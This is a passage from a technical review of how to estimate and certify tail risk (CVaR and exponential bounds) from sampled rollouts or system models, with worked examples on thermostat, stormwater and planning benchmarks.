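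This relies on knowing the scale of the tail. If the mean loss were 1.1 instead of 1, the bound at θ = 0.92 would be infinite, but its estimate would still be finite.

Debiossac, Kiesel and Lutz (2023), in *Convergence to the asymptotic large deviation limit*, found a similar problem in a laboratory experiment. They held a tiny glass particle in a laser beam, applied a delayed feedback force, and measured the work done on the particle and the heat it exchanged. Work and heat had the same mean, but heat had much broader tails. With 5 million recorded trajectories and the exponential rate set to 1 in their units, the estimates for both quantities converged. With the rate set to 6, only the estimate for work converged. Once the number of trajectories was large, adding more did not change the range of usable rates. Debiossac and colleagues warn that the estimators also return values at rates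 where the quantity being estimated does not exist.

### The evidence for the original claim

Chapman and colleagues support their claim only by remarking that CVaR takes more samples to estimate at small α. This is correct, but they give no sampling theorem for the exponential expectation.

Their experiments do not test the claim either. In the thermostat example, they computed the expectation by dynamic programming, using a known model of the system and no sampled runs. They then simulated 100,000 runs from each starting temperature to estimate CVaR at levels down to 0.001. The estimated CVaR was below the bound, as their theorem requires, but they did not estimate the bound from samples, so the experiment does not show how many runs that would have taken.

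The main thermostat results use θ = 14 per degree, which could have made sampling difficult. The violation g can lie anywhere between −0.5 and 2 degrees, so the exponentials can differ by a factor of exp(35), or about 10¹⁵. Whether the average would be noisy in practice depends on how often the temperature goes far outside its range.

Chapman and colleagues chose the rate θ by increasing it until the results stopped visibly improving. This is reasonable with a model, but with sampled runs each increase in θ gives more weight to the largest observed loss, so an apparent improvement can be a result of linearisation.

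### A confidence bound on B(θ) is also one on CVaR

A safety decision needs an upper confidence bound rather than a standard error. Suppose a procedure uses n rollouts to compute a number U that lies above B(θ) with probability at least 1−δ. Since B(θ) is never below CVaR, U also lies above CVaR with at least that probability. The procedure is therefore subject to the limits on all methods for bounding CVaR from data.

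For losses between 0 and 1, this gives two conditions for reporting a bound below 1, the maximum loss:

- **The rate must exceed ln(1/α).** At a lower rate, the floor of ln(1/α)/θ from the previous section is already above 1. The minimum rate is 4.6 at α = 0.01 and 9.2 at α = 0.0001.
- **The campaign must have at least about ln(1/δ)/α rollouts.** This is the limit from the two-policy argument, which applies to any estimate computed from the losses alone. With δ = 0.05, it is about 30,000 failure-free rollouts at α = 0.0001.

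Taking exponentials does not relax the second condition. Accepting more slack does not help either, because an evaluator can report the maximum loss without running any tests.

Duffy and Williamson (2015), in *Estimating large deviation rate functions*, prove that the probability of misestimating the function M(θ) falls exponentially with the number of observations, even for heavy-tailed distributions. But the result is asymptotic, and the decay can be very slow. In their theorem, the probability that the data resemble some other distribution falls roughly as exp(−nH), where H is the relative entropy of that distribution with respect to the true one. If a policy fails with probability α, data without failures resemble data from a policy that never fails, and H is −ln(1−α), or about α. The probability of mistaking the policy for one that never fails is therefore about exp(−αn), which becomes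 small only when n is several times 1/α.

Duffy and Williamson also use a notion of closeness that suits functions with infinite values. Under this notion, a finite curve that rises steeply enough is close to one that jumps to infinity. Such a guarantee is less useful to an evaluator who needs the bound's value at one particular rate.

The number of rollouts in the normal example, 1,340, is below the limit of 30,000 because it depends on the shape of the tail. Suppose instead that one run in 10,000 has a loss of 20 and the losses of the others are standard normal. At α = 0.0001, the CVaR is 20, and so is the bound at θ = 2. In 87% of campaigns of 1,340 rollouts, no such run occurs, and the estimated bound stays near 5.6. The small standard error is valid only if the evaluator has reason to rule out such runs.

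Assuming an upper limit on E[exp(2θL)] is enough to control the variance of the average, and it excludes the loss of 20, so the evaluator does not have to assume that losses are exactly normal. The limit is still an assumption about losses that are not in the data, and it becomes more demanding as θ rises. If the evaluator knows that losses are normal, it is better to estimate their mean and standard deviation, since about 880 rollouts then give the CVaR of 3.96 itself with a standard error of 0.1.

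## How can the bound be kept conservative when it is estimated from data?

The exponential bound B(θ) is never below CVaR, but an estimate of it from n rollouts can be. For example, suppose a policy fails with probability 0.01, with a loss of 1 when it fails and 0 otherwise. At α = 0.01 its CVaR is 1, and at θ = 8 the true bound is 1.004. There is a 37% chance that 100 rollouts include no failures. Every exponential is then 1, so the estimated bound is ln(100)/8 = 0.58, well below the true CVaR.

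The bound is 1.004 in campaigns with one failure, 1.09 with two and 1.14 with three. Even with these higher values included, the average over all campaigns is 0.87, which is also below the true CVaR.

### Why the estimate is too low on average

The average of the exponentials, M̂(θ), is an unbiased estimate of M(θ), but taking its logarithm introduces a downward bias. The logarithm is concave, so an underestimate of M(θ) lowers it by more than an equally large overestimate raises it. Sadana, Delage and Georghiou use this argument in *Mitigating optimistic bias in entropic risk estimation and optimization* to show that the plug-in estimate of the entropic risk, (1/θ) ln M(θ), is too low on average unless the loss is constant. The exponential bound is the entropic risk plus the known number ln(1/α)/θ, so its estimate has the same bias.

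When the sampling error is small, the average shortfall is about θ/2 times the squared standard error. For 1,000 standard normal losses at θ = 2, that is only 0.013. The approximation fails when a few losses dominate the average. For the policy above, it gives 0.06, but the actual shortfall is 0.13.

Sadana and colleagues illustrate the problem with an insurer whose premium equals the entropic risk of a claim. The claims follow a gamma distribution with a mean of 2.4, and the correct premium at θ = 2 is 3.27. Even with 500 past claims, the more risk-averse insurers in their simulations set the premium much too low. Half of M(2) comes from claims above about 4.5, but only about one claim in 90 is that large, so more than half of samples of 50 claims contain none.

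Averaging the estimated bounds from many short campaigns does not remove the bias. For the policy that fails once in 100 runs, that average converges to 0.87. The evaluator should instead pool the exponentials from all campaigns and take the logarithm once, which gives an estimate that converges to 1.004.

The same problem arises in training, where each step estimates risk from a small batch. Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, fine-tune language models on human preferences using risk measures instead of averages. They point out that most risk measures have no unbiased sample estimator, so some training error remains however small the steps are. Their algorithm tracks and corrects the bias during training, leaving only the sampling noise that any such method has.

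### Choosing θ on the same data lowers the estimate further

If an evaluator computes B̂(θ) at many rates and reports the smallest value to get the tightest bound, that value will be too low on average. It is at most B̂(θ*), where θ* is the rate that minimises the true bound, and B̂(θ*) is already too low on average. In 100 rollouts without failures, B̂(θ) is ln(100)/θ, which falls towards 0 as θ rises. The minimised bound is therefore 0, compared with 0.58 at the fixed rate of 8.

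The same effect occurs with normally distributed losses, which have no hidden failures. With 1,000 rollouts and α = 0.001, the minimised estimate is the largest observed loss, as the previous section explained. This estimate is meant to be an upper bound on the CVaR, but it averages 3.24, and the CVaR is 3.37.

The estimated bound can also be too low if the same losses were used to train the policy. *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning* (2021) shows that minimising the EVaR of the observed losses over a model's parameters gives the same parameters as minimising their entropic risk at one particular rate, which depends on the data. A developer who trains this way has chosen both the policy and θ to minimise the bound on the observed losses, and so needs fresh rollouts to support a safety claim.

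### Corrections for the bias

Sadana and colleagues compared the plug-in estimate with five alternatives from the literature:

- **Leave-one-out cross-validation** scores each loss against an estimate from all the others.
- **The optimizer's information criterion** adds a correction based on the sample variance of the exponentials.
- **Maximum likelihood** fits a mixture of normal distributions and computes the entropic risk of the fit.
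- **Median-of-means** splits the data into about √n blocks and takes the median of their estimates.
- **The bootstrap** averages the estimates from resampled data.

Their test used three projects, with losses of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 times the same random quantity, at θ = 3. They drew 1,000 data sets of 10,000 losses each. All the methods did badly on the two larger projects. The cross-validation estimate was too high on average, as theory predicts, but it was below the true risk in more than 75% of data sets. With most methods, the errors were large enough to make the largest project look the least risky, while the corrected estimates favoured the smallest.

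The next table shows where four of these methods go wrong on 100 rollouts of the policy that fails once in 100 runs, at θ = 8 and α = 0.01. Each bound is the method's estimate plus ln(1/α)/θ. The true bound is 1.004.

| Estimator | No failure in the data | One failure in the data |
|---|---|---|
| Plug-in | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| Leave-one-out cross-validation | 0.58 | 4.61 |
| Optimizer's information criterion | 0.58 | 1.12 |
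| Median-of-means | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Bootstrap average | 0.58 | 0.87 |

Cross-validation gives a huge value when the loss left out is the only failure. This raises its average but doesn't help campaigns with no failures. When only one block contains a failure, median-of-means ignores that block. The information criterion adds about twice the shortfall that the small-error formula predicts, but it estimates the variance from the same data, so it adds nothing when all the losses are equal.

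The correction that Sadana and colleagues propose works as follows:

1. Fit a mixture of normal distributions to the n observed losses. The entropic risk of such a mixture has an exact formula.
2. Draw n losses from the fitted mixture and compute the plug-in estimate. Repeat this many times.
3. Find the median amount by which these estimates fall short of the mixture's exact risk.
4. Add that amount to the plug-in estimate from the real data.

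The result depends on the fit in step 1. In tests, a maximum likelihood fit gave corrections that were too small, which led to the development of two other methods, BS-Match and BS-EVT. BS-Match splits the losses into bins, computes the entropic risk of each bin, and adjusts the mixture until its own bins have a similar spread of risks. BS-EVT fits a normal component to the largest loss in each bin. In the three-project test, BS-Match greatly reduced the bias, while BS-EVT overestimated the risk. An evaluator who would rather overestimate risk than underestimate it may prefer BS-EVT, although it isn't guaranteed to overestimate on a new problem.

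The corrections also improved decisions in a simulated insurance market with five households. Ordinary cross-validation chose too small a margin against losses missing from the data. With either correction, the insurer's risk on new data was close to that of a benchmark that set its margin using the test data.

The theory assumes that the probability of a large loss falls fast enough for E[exp(tL)] to be finite at values of t slightly above 2θ, and that the same is true of the fitted distributions. Any bounded loss qualifies. For exponential losses with a mean of 1, the assumption requires θ to be below 0.5, but the tightest bound at α = 0.01 needs θ = 0.87.

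Under these assumptions, the corrected estimate converges to the true risk as n grows. For finite n, the correction is designed to make the estimate's median equal the true risk, so even a perfect correction would leave the estimate too low about half the time. The gap between B(θ) and CVaR may offset some of these errors, but the method doesn't provide a confidence level. It also doesn't help with the 100 rollouts that contain no failures, because a mixture fitted to 100 zeros puts all its probability at zero, and the correction is then zero.

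### A procedure with a confidence guarantee

A safety claim at confidence 1−δ needs an upper confidence bound on M(θ) in place of the average M̂(θ). Suppose that losses lie between 0 and a known maximum H. The evaluator can then proceed in four steps:

1. Before looking at the data, choose a rate θ, or a short list of K rates.
2. For each rate, compute a number U(θ) that is at least M(θ) with probability at least 1−δ/K.
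3. Convert each one into a bound on CVaR, (1/θ) ln(U(θ)/α).
4. Report the smallest of these bounds.

The chance that any of the K numbers is too low is at most K × δ/K = δ. The logarithm preserves order, so if U(θ) is above M(θ), ln U(θ) is above ln M(θ). With probability at least 1−δ, all the converted bounds are therefore valid, including the smallest.

The evaluator can also use some of the rollouts to choose θ and the rest to compute U(θ). This avoids dividing δ but leaves fewer rollouts for the bound.

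Step 2 can use Hoeffding's inequality, but the resulting bound is loose because exp(θL) has a wide range. With H = 1, the inequality adds (exp(θ) − 1) × √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) to the average. At α = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, even a campaign without failures needs about 15,000 rollouts before the bound on CVaR falls below 1.

Akella, Dixit and colleagues (2022), in *Sample-Based Bounds for Coherent Risk Measures*, use the largest observed loss instead. With confidence 1−δ, at most a fraction ε = 1 − δ^(1/n) of all possible runs have a loss above it. The worst case is that this fraction has the maximum loss H and every other run has the largest observed loss L_max, which gives

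U(θ) = (1−ε) exp(θL_max) + ε exp(θH)

This holds for every rate θ at once, because it relies on a single statement about how many runs exceed L_max. Akella and colleagues' minimisation over θ is therefore valid without dividing δ, even though their proof treats one rate at a time.

Because the method uses only the largest loss, a single failure with the maximum loss makes the bound equal to H, however many harmless runs there were. For yes-or-no losses, an exact binomial confidence limit is better. With one failure in 1,000 rollouts, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure probability is 0.0047. At α = 0.01, this limits CVaR to 0.47 when calculated directly from that probability, or to 0.91 when calculated with the exponential bound.

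### The exponential route and the direct route on the same data

Suppose that 1,000 rollouts all have a loss of 0, no loss can exceed 1, α is 0.01 and δ is 0.05. Then ε is 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) = 0.00299. By the argument used earlier for 10,000 failure-free rollouts, CVaR is at most 0.00299/0.01 = 0.30.

For the exponential route, U(θ) is 1 + 0.00299 × (exp(θ) − 1). At θ = 8 this is 9.91, and the bound on CVaR is

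(1/8) × ln(9.91/0.01) = 0.86

The best rate, about 7.65, also gives a bound of 0.86. A rate of 12 gives 0.90, while a rate of 4 gives 1.19, which is useless because no loss exceeds 1. If the evaluator had split δ across ten rates, the bound at θ = 8 would have been 0.93.

More data widens the relative difference between the two routes.

| Rollouts, all without failures | Direct bound on CVaR | Best exponential bound |
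|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.30 | 0.86 |
| 10,000 | 0.030 | 0.65 |
| 100,000 | 0.0030 | 0.51 |

To bring the exponential bound down to 0.30, the evaluator would need about 107 million rollouts without a failure.

Both routes use the same evidence, that at most a fraction ε of runs can fail, and the same worst case, a policy that fails with probability exactly ε. The direct route computes this policy's CVaR and the exponential route computes its EVaR, so the results differ only by the gap between the two risk measures, which is large for rare yes-or-no failures. Taking exponentials does not reduce the sampling uncertainty here, so the extra conservatism has no benefit.

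Akella and colleagues saw a similar difference in a simulation of three robots that had to reach their goals without coming too close to each other. They used 149 runs for each bound, with α = 0.1 and 95% confidence, and repeated the test 50 times. All the bounds were above the values they estimated from 20,000 runs, but the CVaR bounds appeared tighter than the EVaR bounds. They suggest that this is because EVaR is the more conservative measure. Their formulas support this explanation, since with these settings the CVaR bound lies 20% of the way from the largest observed loss to the maximum possible loss, and the EVaR bound about 74%.

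### What knowledge of the tail would reverse the result

The exponential bound can do better if the evaluator knows more about the tail than its maximum. A limit on E[exp(2θL)] would control the variance of M̂(θ), but it is a less helpful example than it seems because it is already an exponential bound at the rate 2θ. For standard normal losses at θ = 2, E[exp(4L)] is 2,981. An evaluator who knew only this number could report a bound of 4.30 at α = 0.0001 without running any tests, while the bound at θ = 2 is 5.61 even if the evaluator knows M(2) exactly.

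Rollouts contribute more when the evaluator knows how widely losses vary but not where they are centred. Suppose the losses are sub-Gaussian with a known width σ, so that ln M(θ) is at most θ × mean + θ²σ²/2 at every rate. The best exponential bound is then

CVaR_α(L) ≤ mean + σ √(2 ln(1/α))

Only the mean is unknown, and all n rollouts help estimate it. Its upper confidence bound is the sample mean plus σ√(2 ln(1/δ)/n). The best rate is √(2 ln(1/α))/σ, which does not depend on the data, so choosing it introduces no bias.

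With σ = 0.05, the exponential bound from the 1,000 losses of 0 is 0.16, while the direct bound, which does not use σ, is 0.30. With only 100 rollouts, the exponential bound is still 0.16, but the direct bound rises to 1. In the 1,000-rollout example, the exponential bound is tighter whenever σ is below about 0.096.

Knowing only that losses lie between 0 and 1 guarantees a width of just σ = 0.5, which gives a bound above 1.5. A width of 0.05 has to come from other knowledge of the system. This is a strong assumption because, if the mean loss is close to 0, it implies that a loss of 1 has a probability below 10⁻⁸⁰. It therefore rules out the failures that the direct route had to allow for.

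## When can the expectation be computed from a model instead of sampled?

An evaluator can compute the exponential moment without running any rollouts if a model gives the probability of each next state for every current state and action, and if these probabilities don't depend on how the system reached its current state. Dynamic programming then works backwards from the last time step to find the expected value of what follows each state. A failure with a probability of one in a million is included in the result with exactly that weight, whereas most test campaigns would miss it.

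### The backward recursion

The bound of Chapman and colleagues uses the expected sum of exp(θ g(X_t)) over the times t = 0, …, T. This is an ordinary additive cost, in which every visit to a state x costs exp(θ g(x)). Let V_t(x) be the smallest expected sum from time t onwards, starting in state x. Then

V_T(x) = exp(θ g(x))

V_t(x) = exp(θ g(x)) + min over actions u of E[V_{t+1}(X_{t+1}) | X_t = x, u]

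We evaluate a fixed policy by replacing the minimum with the action that the policy takes. The bound on CVaR from a starting state x is (1/θ) ln(V_0(x)/α). For a given rate θ, solving the problem once therefore gives the bound at every level α, and the same policy minimises the bound at all levels. We have to solve the problem again for each new θ.

If the loss of a run is instead a total, the sum of c(X_t) over time, its exponential is a product, and the recursion multiplies where the other one adds:

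W_T(x) = exp(θ c(x))

W_t(x) = exp(θ c(x)) × min over actions u of E[W_{t+1}(X_{t+1}) | X_t = x, u]

*On Exponential Utility and Conditional Value-at-Risk as Risk-Averse Performance Criteria* (Smith and Chapman, 2021) traces this kind of planning to a 1972 paper by Howard and Matheson on systems with finitely many states. Engineers have since applied it to missile guidance, inventory control and vehicle suspensions.

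A system with two states, two steps and one action illustrates both recursions. It starts in the normal state, where g is 0, and moves to the fault state with probability 0.001. In the fault state, g is 1, and the system recovers with probability 0.5. At θ = 8, exp(θ) is 2,981, and the additive recursion gives the following values.

| Time | V in the normal state | V in the fault state |
|---|---|---|
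| 2 | 1 | 2,981 |
| 1 | 1 + 0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × 2,981 = 4.98 | 2,981 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2,981 = 4,472 |
| 0 | 1 + 0.999 × 4.98 + 0.001 × 4,472 = 10.45 | not needed |

At α = 0.01, the bound is ln(10.45/0.01)/8 = 0.87, while the true CVaR is 0.20 because the probability of ever entering the fault state is 0.002. At α = 0.1, the same value of 10.45 gives a bound of 0.58.

For the multiplicative recursion, let the loss be the number of time points in the fault state, which is at most 2. At θ = 4, W_1 is 1.05 in the normal state and 1,518 in the fault state, so W_0 is 2.57. At α = 0.01, the bound is 1.39 and the CVaR is 0.25. In both cases the calculation has no sampling error, but the bound is as loose as before.

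A model can also reveal that the expectation is infinite. A sample average can't, because it is always finite. If losses are quadratic and the noise is normal, the exponential moment is infinite at a high enough rate. For example, if X is standard normal, exp(θX²) has an infinite mean when θ is 1/2 or more. Chapman and colleagues mention that control engineers use the term "neurotic breakdown" when a controller breaks down because its setting is too extreme.

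### What the exponential saves in planning

For a fixed policy, an evaluator can compute CVaR itself from the model and doesn't need an exponential bound. The minimum form of CVaR uses the average excess of G over a threshold s, which is the integral of P(G > z) over all z above s. Each P(G > z) is the probability of ever entering a state where g exceeds z, which an ordinary recursion computes. If temperatures in the thermostat example are rounded to 0.1 °C, g has 26 possible values, so about 25 recursions give the exact CVaR of the rounded model at every level.

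The exponential helps find a good policy. With CVaR, the best action can depend on what has already happened. Suppose a system first loses 10 with probability 0.1 and nothing otherwise. The operator then takes either a certain loss of 3 or a 20% chance of losing 12. At α = 0.1, the four possible rules give these results.

| Rule | CVaR of the total loss |
|---|---|
| Always pay | 13 |
| Always take the chance | 14 |
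| Pay only after a first loss | 13 |
| Take the chance only after a first loss | 12.4 |

After a first loss, the run is already in the worst tenth, so only the average further loss matters. Taking the chance adds 2.4 on average, which makes it the better option. After a harmless start, taking the chance would create new tail losses, so paying is better. The exponential criterion leads to the same choice in both cases, because an earlier loss of y multiplies the exponentials of both options by exp(θy) and leaves their order unchanged. The operator always pays if θ is above about 0.047 and always takes the chance if it is lower, so the best CVaR this criterion can achieve is 13.

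Planning for CVaR therefore needs an extra state variable. In the method of Bäuerle and Ott, the planner fixes a threshold s and tracks how much of it earlier losses have used. With s = 10 in the example, a first loss uses all of s. Paying then gives an excess of 3, while taking the chance gives an average excess of 2.4. After a harmless start, paying gives no excess and taking the chance gives an average of 0.4. The planner then repeats the calculation for other values of s. The extra variable ranges as widely as the total loss, and combining it with every state makes the problem larger. For a loss defined as a maximum, the variable would be the largest violation so far. Chapman and colleagues avoid adding this variable because its range may be large.

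Chow and co-authors track the level of CVaR instead, which always lies between 0 and 1. Their method uses a decomposition of CVaR over the outcomes i of the next step:

CVaR_α(L) = max over ξ of Σ pᵢ ξᵢ CVaR_{αξᵢ}(L | outcome i)

The weights ξ follow the same rule as in the reweighting form, and the level after outcome i is αξᵢ. Chapman and colleagues used this method in a 2019 conference paper, but by 2021 they had written that nobody knew whether the algorithm gives an upper or a lower bound on the best CVaR.

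The decomposition is correct for evaluating a policy but can fail when used to choose one. In a small example, a coin toss that lands heads brings a loss of 3. After tails, the operator either pays 6 or accepts a 40% chance of losing 10. At α = 0.5, paying has a CVaR of 6 and taking the chance has a CVaR of 5.8. If the action is fixed first, the decomposition gives both values correctly. It assigns a level u to tails and 1 − u to heads, and the worst u is 1 for paying and 0.4 for taking the chance.

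A backward recursion reverses this order. It finds the better action after tails separately for each u, then finds the worst u. The worst u is 2/3, where both actions give a value of 5.0. No policy has a CVaR of 5.0, because a real operator has to choose without knowing u. Choosing the action last can only lower the result, so apart from any rounding of the levels, the recursion's value is never above the best achievable CVaR. It may therefore understate the risk, so it can't serve as a safety certificate.

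Chapman and colleagues also propose a risk measure for total costs that needs neither an extra variable nor a rate. It lets the probability of each next state grow by a factor of at most (1/α)^(1/T) per step, which is 1.78 for 12 steps at α = 0.001. Over a run, the factors multiply to at most 1/α. This measure is never above CVaR, so keeping it within a limit doesn't show that CVaR is within the limit.

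### Two systems computed from a model

Chapman and colleagues tested the exponential bound on two simulated systems. For each, they computed a certified set, the starting states from which the bound stays within a limit r. They compared this set with an estimate of the true safe set, the starting states from which the same policy keeps CVaR within r.

One system is the thermostat that should keep a room between 20 and 21 °C over 12 five-minute steps. Under the published parameters, the control can change the next temperature by at most about 0.4 °C, while a random disturbance can add or subtract up to 0.5 °C, so no policy can rule out a violation. The disturbance had three versions, skewed left, skewed right and not skewed.

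Chapman and colleagues ran the recursion on a grid of temperatures from 18 to 23 °C in steps of 0.1 °C, at every whole rate θ from 3 to 20. They stopped at 20 because a single term can reach exp(40), about 2 × 10¹⁷, at that rate, which they considered manageable on a personal computer. They divided each solution by α to get the bounds at α = 0.99, 0.05, 0.01, 0.005 and 0.001. They estimated the true safe sets from their 100,000 simulated runs per starting temperature, 100 of which fall in the tail at the smallest level.

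The certified sets lay inside the estimated safe sets. No single rate was best for every starting temperature, level and disturbance. The paper presents the sets for θ = 14 because that rate did well at small α. An evaluator could instead keep all 18 solutions and certify any starting temperature that passes at one or more rates. This needs no statistical correction because the expectations don't come from data. However, different starting temperatures may need different policies.

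The other system has two stormwater tanks joined by an automated valve and runs for 24 five-minute steps. The tanks can hold 3.5 and 5 feet of water, and g is the larger overflow, or zero if neither tank overflows. The runoff has a mean of 12.2 cubic feet per second and follows a discrete distribution that resembles the output of a simulated storm. At θ = 22, the certified sets contained the following shares of the starting water levels in the estimated safe sets.

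| Limit r on CVaR | α = 0.99 | α = 0.05 | α = 0.01 | α = 0.005 | α = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 feet | 74.3% | 77.3% | 76.6% | 76.0% | 72.5% |
| 1 foot | 82.9% | 84.2% | 83.1% | 83.0% | 81.2% |
| 1.5 feet | 84.4% | 75.6% | 71.2% | 69.9% | 66.0% |

The bound therefore rejected about 16% to 34% of the starting levels that were safe under this policy. These shares are modest compared with the gaps for rare yes-or-no failures. They also stayed fairly stable at small CVaR levels, except with the 1.5-foot limit.

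These figures compare the bound only with the CVaR of the policy that minimises the bound. A policy that minimises CVaR directly could be safe from more starting levels, and the certified sets would then be a smaller share of the levels that can be made safe. The shares also depend on the limits chosen. Because g is never negative here, the bound for a sum of 25 terms is at least ln(25/α)/22. At α = 0.001 this is 0.46 feet, so with a limit of 0.4 feet the certified set would be empty, even if some starting levels never led to an overflow.

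### Later planners with exponential criteria

Later work searches over θ. *RASR* (Hau, Petrik and colleagues, 2022) plans for the best EVaR of a discounted return, in which a reward at time t is multiplied by γ^t, with γ below 1. The discount shrinks later rewards inside the exponential, so the rate at time t is θγ^t. The planner therefore becomes less risk-averse over time, and the best action in a state can depend on the time.

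EVaR has no backward recursion, but it is the best exponential bound over all rates, so a policy with the best EVaR is also best for the exponential criterion at some rate. Hau and colleagues solve the problem on a grid of rates and prove how fine the grid has to be. At α = 0.01, about 76 rates are enough to keep the error within 1% of the range of possible returns.

They compared the resulting policies on three small benchmark problems, using the EVaR of the return at α = 0.01, where higher values are better.

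| Planning method | River-swim | Population | Inventory |
|---|---|---|---|
| RASR | 50 | −7,020 | 294 |
| Same recursion with a constant rate | 50 | −8,291 | 290 |
| Chow and co-authors | 23 | −7,238 | 290 |
| A risk-neutral method | 7 | −7,259 | 287 |

RASR had an advantage in this comparison because it optimises the measure used for scoring. Hau and colleagues report that it also did better than the other methods when they scored the policies by CVaR or VaR.

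*Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures* (2025) shows that the best policy under the exponential criterion changes at only finitely many values of the rate θ, so a planner can compute every policy that is best at some rate. The planner then calculates the CVaR of each policy from the model and keeps the policy with the best CVaR. It uses the exponential criterion only to generate candidates, so the criterion's looseness doesn't affect the reported risk.

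The test problem had 20 candidate policies for a shop that can stock up to 10 items and reorders over 10 periods with random demand. The table gives the CVaR of the return, where higher is better, and the chance that the return is at most a quarter of the best achievable average.

| Planning method | CVaR, α = 0.05 | CVaR, α = 0.1 | Very low return, per million runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the 20 candidates | 32.54 | 35.56 | 12.6 |
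| Best exponential bound | 32.28 | 35.46 | 23.3 |
| Best average return | 31.45 | 34.68 | 111 |
| Risk measure applied at every step | 30.00 | 33.80 | 1,540 |
| True optimum, with memory | not reported | not reported | 0.63 |

The candidates improved CVaR by about 3% over the risk-neutral policy. They reduced the chance of a very low return by a factor of nine, but a policy that also tracks the accumulated return reduces it by a further factor of 20. This gap arises because a shop far behind its target should order differently from one that has already reached it. The paper reports that the gap can become insignificant in a second test problem, which has a single goal and few rewards along the way.

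The same approach can work inside a controller that replans as the robot moves. In *Risk-Sensitive Motion Planning using Entropic Value-at-Risk*, Dixit, Ahmadi and Burdick (2020) keep the EVaR of a robot's intrusion into moving obstacles below a limit. They assume each obstacle has a finite list of possible movements with known probabilities, so the expectation is a short sum.

All these methods need the transition probabilities. A simulator that only produces runs isn't enough, because estimating the expectation from those runs brings back the sampling problem. The number of states also has to be manageable. A grid with 50 values per variable has 2,500 points for two variables, as in the tank system, but about 10¹⁷ for ten.

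### Conservative for the model, not for the world

A bound computed from a model is never below the model's CVaR, but it can be below the real system's CVaR. In the two-state example, the bound of 0.87 happens to be loose enough to stay above the real system's CVaR as long as the real fault probability is below about 0.0044, which is 4.4 times the assumed value.

If the fault probability is estimated from data, confidence in the estimate depends on how much data there is. Showing with 95% confidence that the probability is below 0.0044 takes about 690 observed steps from the normal state without a fault. Each run has two steps, so this takes about 345 fault-free runs, the same number a direct test would need to show that CVaR is at most 0.87. Using the model therefore moves the sampling to the fitting stage without reducing it.

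A model saves data when a failure takes several steps, each of which is fairly common. Suppose a failure requires three faults in a row, each with probability 0.01. An evaluator who observes 1,000 steps from each of the three states will see about 10 faults in each. Multiplying the three estimates gives a failure probability of about one in a million, with a relative error of roughly 55%. Observing one such failure directly would take about a million runs.

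This saving depends on the assumption that the current state determines each fault's probability. If a failing power supply causes all three faults together in one of every 10,000 runs, the real failure probability is 100 times the model's figure. The 3,000 observed steps would probably not reveal the shared cause.

The stormwater example relies on a similar assumption. Chapman and colleagues draw the runoff independently for each five-minute step, so heavy and light intervals partly cancel over two hours. Their mean and variance give the total inflow a standard deviation of about 4,600 cubic feet, or 0.16 feet of water in the first tank. In a real storm, heavy runoff tends to persist. If the runoff stayed at one random value for the full two hours, the standard deviation would be nearly five times as large, or 0.8 feet. Runoff in a single step would have the same distribution in both cases,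 so we could not tell them apart using data on single steps.

Planning with a range of possible models addresses part of this problem. Hau and colleagues put a probability distribution over transition models and apply the same exponential criterion to both uncertainty about the model and randomness within it. They prove that if the true model is redrawn at every step, planning reduces to using the average transition probabilities. They leave the case of a fixed but unknown model to future work.

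Tail probabilities depend on whether an unknown fault probability is redrawn at every step or stays fixed. Suppose a component's fault probability per step is either 0 or 0.02, with equal chances. If it is redrawn at every step, the chance of three faults in a row is 0.01³, or one in a million. If it stays fixed, the chance is half of 0.02³, or four in a million. Using the average of 0.01 in the fixed case would understate the risk by a factor of four, and the factor doubles with each additional fault in the sequence.

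## What other methods can assess a rare tail with limited data?

The direct estimate and the exponential average both depend on rare bad runs. Other methods make bad runs more common, extrapolate from moderately bad ones, or use knowledge from outside the test data. They differ in what they need and in whether their mistakes tend to understate the risk.

| Method | What it needs | What it returns | Does it err on the safe side? |
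|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | A simulator with adjustable, known probabilities | An estimate | No, it is usually too low if the new probabilities neglect a type of failure |
| Extreme value theory | A few dozen or more large losses and a smooth tail | An estimate, even for levels beyond the data | No |
| Moment bounds | The standard deviation or another moment | An upper bound | Yes, if the moment is known rather than estimated |
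| Simulation certificates | Independent rollouts, an accurate simulator and a maximum loss | An upper confidence bound | Yes, with probability at least 1−δ |
| Auxiliary-model bounds | A cheaper model, a limit on its error and a maximum loss | An upper bound | Yes, if the limit on the error is correct |

### Importance sampling

An evaluator who controls a simulator can make dangerous conditions more common and then correct for the change. Suppose that the random inputs x of a rollout have probability P(x) under test conditions and Q(x) under the new conditions, called the proposal. Each rollout then gets the weight w = P(x)/Q(x), and the CVaR estimate becomes

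estimate = min over s of { s + (1/(αn)) Σ wᵢ max(Lᵢ − s, 0) }

For standard normal losses, a simple proposal is a normal distribution centred on the VaR with the same spread. About half of the rollouts then fall in the tail, each with a small weight. The next table compares the number of rollouts needed for a standard error of 0.01, a tenth of the value used in earlier tables.

| Level α | Direct estimate | Importance sampling |
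|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 211,000 | 1,650 |
| 0.001 | 1.44 million | 1,320 |
| 0.0001 | 10.9 million | 1,150 |

The number of rollouts needed no longer grows as α shrinks. The lower bounds in the third section still hold, because they apply to rollouts drawn under test conditions. In *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling*, Tamar, Glassner and Mannor (2015) used importance sampling to train a Tetris controller on its CVaR, and reported significantly better performance than without importance sampling.

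The normal example is unusually easy because the evaluator knows where the tail is. Suppose instead that a policy fails with probability 0.001, half the time because of heavy rain and half because of a sensor fault. The evaluator suspects only rain and chooses a proposal that makes rain failures 100 times more likely and sensor failures 100 times less likely. In 1,000 rollouts there are about 50 rain failures, each with a weight of 0.01, and almost certainly no sensor failures. At α = 0.01 the estimated CVaR is then about 0.05, with a standard error of 0.007, while the true value is 0.1. About one in 200 such sets of rollouts includes a sensor failure, whose weight of 100 raises the estimated CVaR to 1.

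Drawing half of the rollouts from the original conditions prevents such extreme weights, because no weight can then exceed 2. But it would probably still miss the sensor failures, since the 500 ordinary rollouts would have a 78% chance of including none.

When rollouts are long, a few of them can also dominate the estimate, even if the proposal changes each step only slightly, because a rollout's weight is the product of the weights of its steps. Over 1,000 steps, a weight of 0.99 per step multiplies to about 0.00004, and a weight of 1.01 per step to about 21,000.

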